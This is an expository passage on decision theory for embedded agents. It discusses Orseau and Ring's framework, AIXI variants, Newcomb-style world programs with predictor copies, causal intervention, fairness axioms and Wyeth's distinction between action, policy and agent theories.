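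### Choosing an initial program inside the world

Russell and Subramanian's designer and machine are separate from the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop that separation. The environment computes the agent, and it can alter or destroy it. One chooses only the program π₁ with which the agent starts:

π* = argmax over π₁ of at most l bits of V(π₁)

V(h) = the sum over all π of ρ(π | h) × [γ × u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

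Here h is the sequence of programs the agent has been so far, and hπ is that sequence followed by π. The environment turns the agent into π next with probability ρ(π | h), u is the utility, and γ is a weight that depends on the time step. The formula contains no actions because the agent's behavior is part of how the environment develops.

One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, whether or not anything in the square represents this goal.

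The length limit l ensures that a maximum exists, since without it the optimal program might be infinitely long. According to Orseau and Ring, the definition also "circumvents" the self-reference that arises when an agent inside the world calculates the consequences of its own actions. The definition assigns a value to each initial program and selects the program with the highest value, which deals with self-reference only as far as doing so helps it.

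That is right as long as ρ does not depend on which program the argmax selects. They describe environments that always give one particular agent a reward of 0 and all others 1, but these do not cause a contradiction, because the argmax selects a different program. Only an environment that penalised whichever program the argmax selects would bring back the contradiction.

A related problem remains in choosing the initial program. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, but that the programmers are part of the environment too. If ρ described the programmers completely enough to assign probability one to the program they write, every other initial program would have probability zero. The value of each of those other programs would then depend on what follows from an event that cannot happen, as the value of A =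 2 did.

### Recent work on embedded agents

Much recent work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the argmax over policies of expected reward. AIXI ignores the computation needed to find that policy. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares it with agents whose computational work counts, including the work of choosing what to compute and what to keep for later. The paper draws on bounded optimality, so it still uses Russell and Subramanian's change from choosing actions to choosing programs.

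Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent learns with limited capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues represent an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. Under the objective they propose, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. Their criticism describes Orseau and Ring's paper fairly, but it does not apply to the argmax, which also ranges over initial programs that keep learning.

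Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its own policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent considers many possible universes, each of which includes a policy for the agent itself. To evaluate an action, it gives more weight to the universes that fit that action and calculates its expected reward from them. These possible versions of the agent have much the same role as the other agents in the commenter's axioms, since some of them take the action that the real agent rejects. Meulemans and colleagues offer this as a substitute for reasoning about what would happen if a deterministic algorithm returned a different output.

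The drawback is that the payoff of an untaken action now depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes that departing from its usual policy is strong evidence of living in a universe with low rewards, it never departs from the policy and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make exactly that policy the agent's best response. Such a belief is similar to the five-and-ten agent's claim that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing. W1 and W2 rule it out because they fix what every agent receives.

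In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together. They show that this kind of prediction can fail even in a world that repeats each action back to the agent, if an adversary chooses the actions. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one fixes this for deterministic worlds. They leave open whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. They write that Orseau and Ring's most general model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

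An earlier book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), objects more specifically that the framework provides no way to compute ρ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The commenter's axioms have the same weakness, with Receives in place of ρ. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can treat it as a function from his choices to rewards, so he only has to find the best input. Emmy is part of her environment and has no such function. The argmax over agents gives her a consistent way to choose once somebody has written down what every possible agent in her place would receive.

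## Stating how the world depends on the agent

To state what every possible agent would receive, we have to specify what changes when an agent X replaces the real one. This is simple in Slepnev's code for Newcomb's problem, because world() calls agent() by name in two places, and putting X in both gives world(X). But a predictor might run a rewritten version of the agent's program, and then it is unclear whether X should replace that version too.

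### A predictor with its own version of the agent

*Controlling Constant Programs* contains a world of this kind:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

As before, agent2() returns the same number as agent() without resembling it. We assume that this equality has a proof.

Suppose X replaces only agent(). Let S be the amount in the second box, which depends on agent2() and is therefore the same for every X. The world axioms are then:

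(N1) For all X: Decides(X) = 1 ⇒ Receives(X) = S

(N2) For all X: Decides(X) = 2 ⇒ Receives(X) = S + 1,000

We keep the other argmax axioms, under which BestX is an agent with the highest payoff, Decision is what BestX decides, and both actions have takers. Then:

1. Some agent takes both boxes and receives S + 1,000, so BestX receives at least that much.
2. An agent that takes one box receives only S, so BestX takes both.
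3. Decision = 2.

The proof works whether S is 1,000,000 or 0. But if the real agent follows it and returns 2, agent2() also returns 2, so the second box is empty and the agent gets 1,000.

If X replaces agent2() too, the prediction matches X's choice. The world axioms are then W1 and W2, Decision is 1, and the real agent gets 1,000,000.

In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov described a version in which the world runs agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). All three return the same number, but agent3() appears nowhere in the world's code. Replacing only exact copies of agent3() with a possible output X changes nothing, so every X yields the same amount.

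| What X replaces | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes | Decision | What the real agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent() | S | S + 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Both programs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Neither | The same for every X | The same for every X | Not provable | Nothing, if it waits for a proof |

The axioms that lead to the wrong decision are consistent. In one model, S is 0, C takes one box and receives 0, and K takes both and receives 1,000, so BestX is K and Decision is 2. The axioms are also true of the programs in one sense, because world2() returns S if we replace agent() with "return 1" and leave agent2() alone. So we can't find the fault by searching for a model or by checking the axioms against the code.

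Slepnev's test compares what the world returns for different versions of agent(). It has the same gap, because whoever runs it must decide whether to change agent2() along with agent(). One commenter had hoped for a standard that didn't depend on the agent's algorithm, just as the length of a route in the travelling salesman problem doesn't depend on how one finds it. Slepnev answered that although agent() cannot see where the world ends and the agent begins, "we can see that!" This is true of his original code, but in Nesov's version with three programs, we would first have to prove that the programs are equivalent.

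### Whether the axioms presuppose the answer

Nesov objected to Ax2 on the grounds that most of the work of deciding is finding how the payoff depends on the action. The two versions of world(X) support him, since they differ only in whether the predictor changes with the agent, and that difference determines the decision. Whoever writes the axioms therefore settles the disputed part of Newcomb's problem before the agent decides.

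The commenter replied that Ax2 could stand for the result of earlier reasoning. The reply is correct here, because the code of world2() and a proof that agent2() equals agent() together imply Ax2.

The reply doesn't fully apply to W1 and W2, because they also describe agents that aren't in the world. A proof that agent2() returns the same number as agent() doesn't show that agent2() returns the same number as "return 1". Deriving W1 and W2 requires the further rule that X replaces everything that provably returns the same number as the real agent. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the code.

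One could avoid listing the copies by inferring the dependence first. The agent would search for Nesov's utility function F and then define Receives(X) as F(Decides(X)), which yields W1 and W2. But once the agent has F, it can take the action with the highest value, so quantifying over agents adds little.

Nesov wanted the agent itself to reconstruct the dependence, but he also explained how to prepare a problem that states it. If the problem is given as a program world3(action), one replaces the parameter with a call to agent() and keeps no record of where the parameter was. He added that the problem statement then needs a payoff only for the actual world. The argmax axioms, by contrast, must state what K receives even if no such agent ever exists.

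Another LessWrong participant preferred the opposite convention, in which the world program takes the agent's strategy as an argument and contains no other reference to the agent's choices. A compiler could check this by looking for undefined symbols. Someone objected that no such check would find a copy of the agent's code that had every symbol renamed and ran inside several layers of emulators. The reply was that the world is like a challenge written before the strategy exists, so its author must include the rules for making any copies of the agent. This rule is sensible for people who set problems, but it doesn't help an agent in a world that nobody wrote to this format.

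### How a proof search finds the copy

Slepnev's agent, which searches for proofs about the payoff of each action, needs no list of its copies. Let A be the output of agent(), P the output of agent2() and U the output of world2(). The search can proceed as follows:

1. Prove P = A by comparing the code of the two programs, without working out which number they return.
2. Suppose A = 1. Then P = 1, the second box holds 1,000,000, and U = 1,000,000.
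3. Suppose A = 2. Then P = 2, the second box is empty, and U = 1,000.
4. Compare the two payoffs and return 1.

The first line replaces what had to be done by hand when writing W1 and W2. It also works when the world contains only agent1() and agent2(), provided the agent can prove that both equal agent3().

That proof may be hard to find. One commenter pointed out that many programs compute the same function, and that an agent with finite resources may be able to prove something about one of them but not about another. Nesov agreed that the way a program defines the payoff matters. A predictor with sufficiently obscure code could therefore prevent the agent from finding the proof.

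Without a proof of P = A, the agent can show only that taking one box pays S and taking both pays S + 1,000, where S is unknown. Neither statement has the form "A = a ⇒ U = u" with a definite number for u, so Slepnev's agent has no definite payoffs to compare and falls back on its default. N1 and N2 instead lead to a definite recommendation that costs the agent 999,000.

### Replacing the calls with constants

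The commenter who wanted to do without proofs suggested replacing the calls to agent() with each number in turn and keeping the best. This in effect compares agents directly, where each value of X is a program that always returns the same number.

The method goes wrong with world2() because the agent has to run agent2() to learn what the world returns. If agent2() is the agent's own code with the names changed, it starts the same calculation, which runs another copy of agent2(), and so on without end. If agent2() instead finds its answer by a shortcut and halts, the second box has the same contents in every trial. The agent then finds that returning 2 pays 1,000 more than returning 1, so it returns 2. The only correct prediction is therefore 2, and the agent gets 1,000.

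A proof search runs neither program, so it avoids the endless loop. In a comment on Nesov's post, someone suggested the method with constants, and the person who replied pointed to world2().

### Setting the action by hand in a causal graph

The same choice arises in causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. One common version uses a graph with a node for each quantity and arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if the agent took action 1, one makes a causal intervention, which means cutting the arrows into the action node, setting the node to 1, and working out the effects along the remaining arrows.

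In Newcomb's problem the prediction comes before the choice, and no arrow leads from the choice to the prediction. Intervening on the action therefore leaves the contents of the second box unchanged, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking only the second. For this problem, the intervention is equivalent to replacing only agent().

Soares and Fallenstein show the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, and both players get 1, when they would each have got 2 by cooperating.

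Their alternative is a graph in which one node represents the output of the decision algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions. Changing this node changes both actions, so cooperating gives the better outcome. This corresponds to replacing agent() and agent2() together. But someone has to draw the graph and recognise that the two players run the same algorithm, even if it is written in a different programming language for each.

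Recognising exact copies isn't enough either. Suppose the other player does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. To get this right, the graph must include both the algorithm and a source of randomness that sometimes reverses its output. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for constructing such graphs.

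Under causal intervention, the recommendation can also depend on when the agent chooses, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose an agent can rewrite itself shortly before someone copies it and makes it play against the copy. If it makes itself a cooperator, the copy will be one too, so causal decision theory recommends the change. If the agent can instead rewrite itself just after the copying, the theory holds the copy fixed and recommends no change, although the two will still make the same choice.

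A blackmail example shows how much this can cost. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and may release a virus that costs the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the prediction from the old code as independent of anything it does now, so it pays. If it is sure it will be threatened, it may also spend up to $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse.

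A proof search handles this case without anyone marking where the researcher runs the old code. The version that starts with the best outcome looks for a proof that one of the agent's policies leads to a loss of 0. There is no such proof for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay, but there is one for refusing, so the agent refuses. That proof must also show that the researcher's copy would refuse.

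In Slepnev's thread, Benja Fallenstein described how one might model a decision causally, by changing only one's own future state, and rejected the method because it recommends defecting against an identical copy. Another commenter wanted to keep it, replying that people ordinarily mean physical suppositions of this kind when they say "could", and that logical ones should supplement them. People often have to predict physical effects without proving anything, but this doesn't show that one should hold a copy's action fixed.

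### Payoffs that depend on the agent's code

Even if we know every place where the agent's output matters, a world may respond to something else about the agent. Consider a world that pays 1,000,000 to a program that returns 1 within a hundred steps, nothing to a slower program that returns 1, and 1,000 to any program that returns 2. The following agents form a model of the argmax axioms with these payoffs:

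| Agent | Decides | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| C, fast | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| L, slow | 1 | 0 |
| K | 2 | 1,000 |

BestX is C and Decision is 1. If the real agent finds the best agent's action by searching for a proof, which takes far more than a hundred steps, it returns 1, as C does, but receives 0. It would have received 1,000 by returning 2. The axioms are consistent and correctly identify the best agent, but the real agent doesn't get the same payoff by copying that agent's action.

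We can exclude such worlds with an axiom:

(Fair) For all X and Y: Decides(X) = Decides(Y) ⇒ Receives(X) = Receives(Y)

An agent M that takes Decision makes the same decision as BestX, so by this axiom it receives the same payoff. Under the axiom, the payoff depends only on the decision.

Adding Fair does not repair the example. C and L make the same decision, so Fair would imply 1,000,000 = 0. The contradiction is useful because it shows whoever wrote the axioms that imitation is unsafe in this world. But N1 and N2 satisfy Fair, since under them every agent that takes both boxes receives S + 1,000. Adding Fair therefore doesn't expose the mistake of holding the predictor fixed.

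Whether a world satisfies Fair also depends on what counts as a decision. In the transparent-boxes problem, an agent that always takes only the large box gets a million. An agent that would take both boxes if the large one were full, but only the large one if it were empty, finds it empty and gets nothing. Both agents take one box but receive different payoffs, so Fair fails if decisions are actions. If Decides(X) is a mapping from observations to actions, the two agents decide differently and Fair holds.

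### Which problems are fair?

The commenter who proposed the constants asked whether the method would break if the payoff depended on how long the agent thinks. Slepnev said it would, and that it would also break if the world read the agent's source code. The commenter described three possibilities: a world that runs the agent and examines its intermediate steps, one that reads a number off a sheet of paper and analyses the handwriting, and one that reads the number but ignores the handwriting. Slepnev meant the third.

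He counted Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to the choice and not to the reasoning behind it. He did not count as fair the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player that wants to cooperate safely seems to need to examine how the other reasons. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a participant used "fair" differently, for problems in which the payoff of each action has an easy proof. The world with the hundred-step limit violates the axiom even though its payoff for each program may be easy to prove.

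Leaving out a world that penalises one particular program seems justified, since any program could be the one penalised. Leaving out every world where thinking has harmful side effects is harder to justify. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, with some actions requiring more computation than others, and no one designed this environment to punish the agent. A causal graph with a single node for the action also has trouble representing this case, because it omits the transistors that produce the heat.

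Ordinary bargaining can violate the axiom too. In a game from Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent predicts people very well, so he writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

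Suppose the human would instead write 1 against a program known always to write 9. That program gets $9. If the agent that predicts him also writes 9, the human writes 9 too, so the total is 18 and the agent gets nothing. The two programs make the same decision and receive different payoffs, even though the human isn't trying to punish anyone's code. Treating the agent's whole strategy as its decision would restore Fair only if the human responded to the strategy itself, but here he responds to the agent's reputation.

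### Theories of action, policy and agent

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth argues that disputes about the best decision theory often mix up questions that rest on different assumptions. The sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, defines the three kinds of theory briefly:

- Action theory looks for the best action and separates the decision-maker from the rest of the world. It includes causal decision theory.
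- Policy theory looks for the best rule for choosing actions, in a world that may read that rule.
- Agent theory looks for the best agent to build physically, and takes the cost of computation into account.

In the axioms, the distinction is about what Receives(X) may depend on. N1 and N2 belong to action theory because they change X's action and hold the prediction fixed. W1 and W2 let the prediction follow X's choice, as policy theory does. The world with the hundred-step limit requires agent theory, because a designer who installs C there gets the million, but an agent that only imitates C's action gets nothing.

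Wyeth would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but his reason comes from action theory. The predictor may be simulating him, so he thinks there is about a 50% chance that he is the simulation. If he is, taking one box puts a million in the box for the real player, and if he isn't, it costs him 1,000. At even odds the average gain is 499,500, assuming he cares what the real player gets. He would take both boxes if he knew he wasn't in a simulation, and he says the argument doesn't apply to a predictor that reads his neurons directly. A proof that agent2() equals agent() would still support taking one box with such a predictor, because it doesn't matter how agent2() reaches its answer.

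He also questions why policy theory should let a world read an agent's policy but not its program. But removing that restriction makes the problem much less definite. The best program for one computer may not run on another. If a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat, so an argmax over everything one could build might select something that makes no decisions.

Wyeth expects action theory to be more useful in practice. He doubts that an agent could work out its logical connections to other agents with reasonable effort, and suspects that these connections weaken quickly between complex systems that aren't exact copies. That is plausible, but the connection need not be perfect to affect the decision. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, cooperation is better whenever the other player matches the agent more than 75% of the time. How hard such connections are to find, and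 how strong they are in real systems, are open empirical questions.

Work in 2026 that builds on Wyeth's distinction treats the three theories as perspectives within one field. It defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The function may call the procedure several times, with different beliefs and available actions, but it may not read the procedure's code. This definition excludes problems that reward an agent for having particular code, but it allows predictors that check what the procedure would do in a situation that never arises.

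The definition also lets one check whether a problem's description is true for a given procedure. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. The agent learns that smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. If everyone in the problem follows causal decision theory and therefore smokes, that statistic cannot hold among them. The 2026 work calls such a problem miscalibrated for the procedure and argues against judging the procedure by it.

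By this standard, a procedure that chooses a whole policy in advance does best on average in the transparent-boxes problem. But it requires the probabilities from before any observations, which the problem doesn't give. The definition also doesn't identify the agent's copies. For world2(), whoever writes the problem still has to notice that agent2() is equivalent to the agent and replace it with a second call to the decision procedure.
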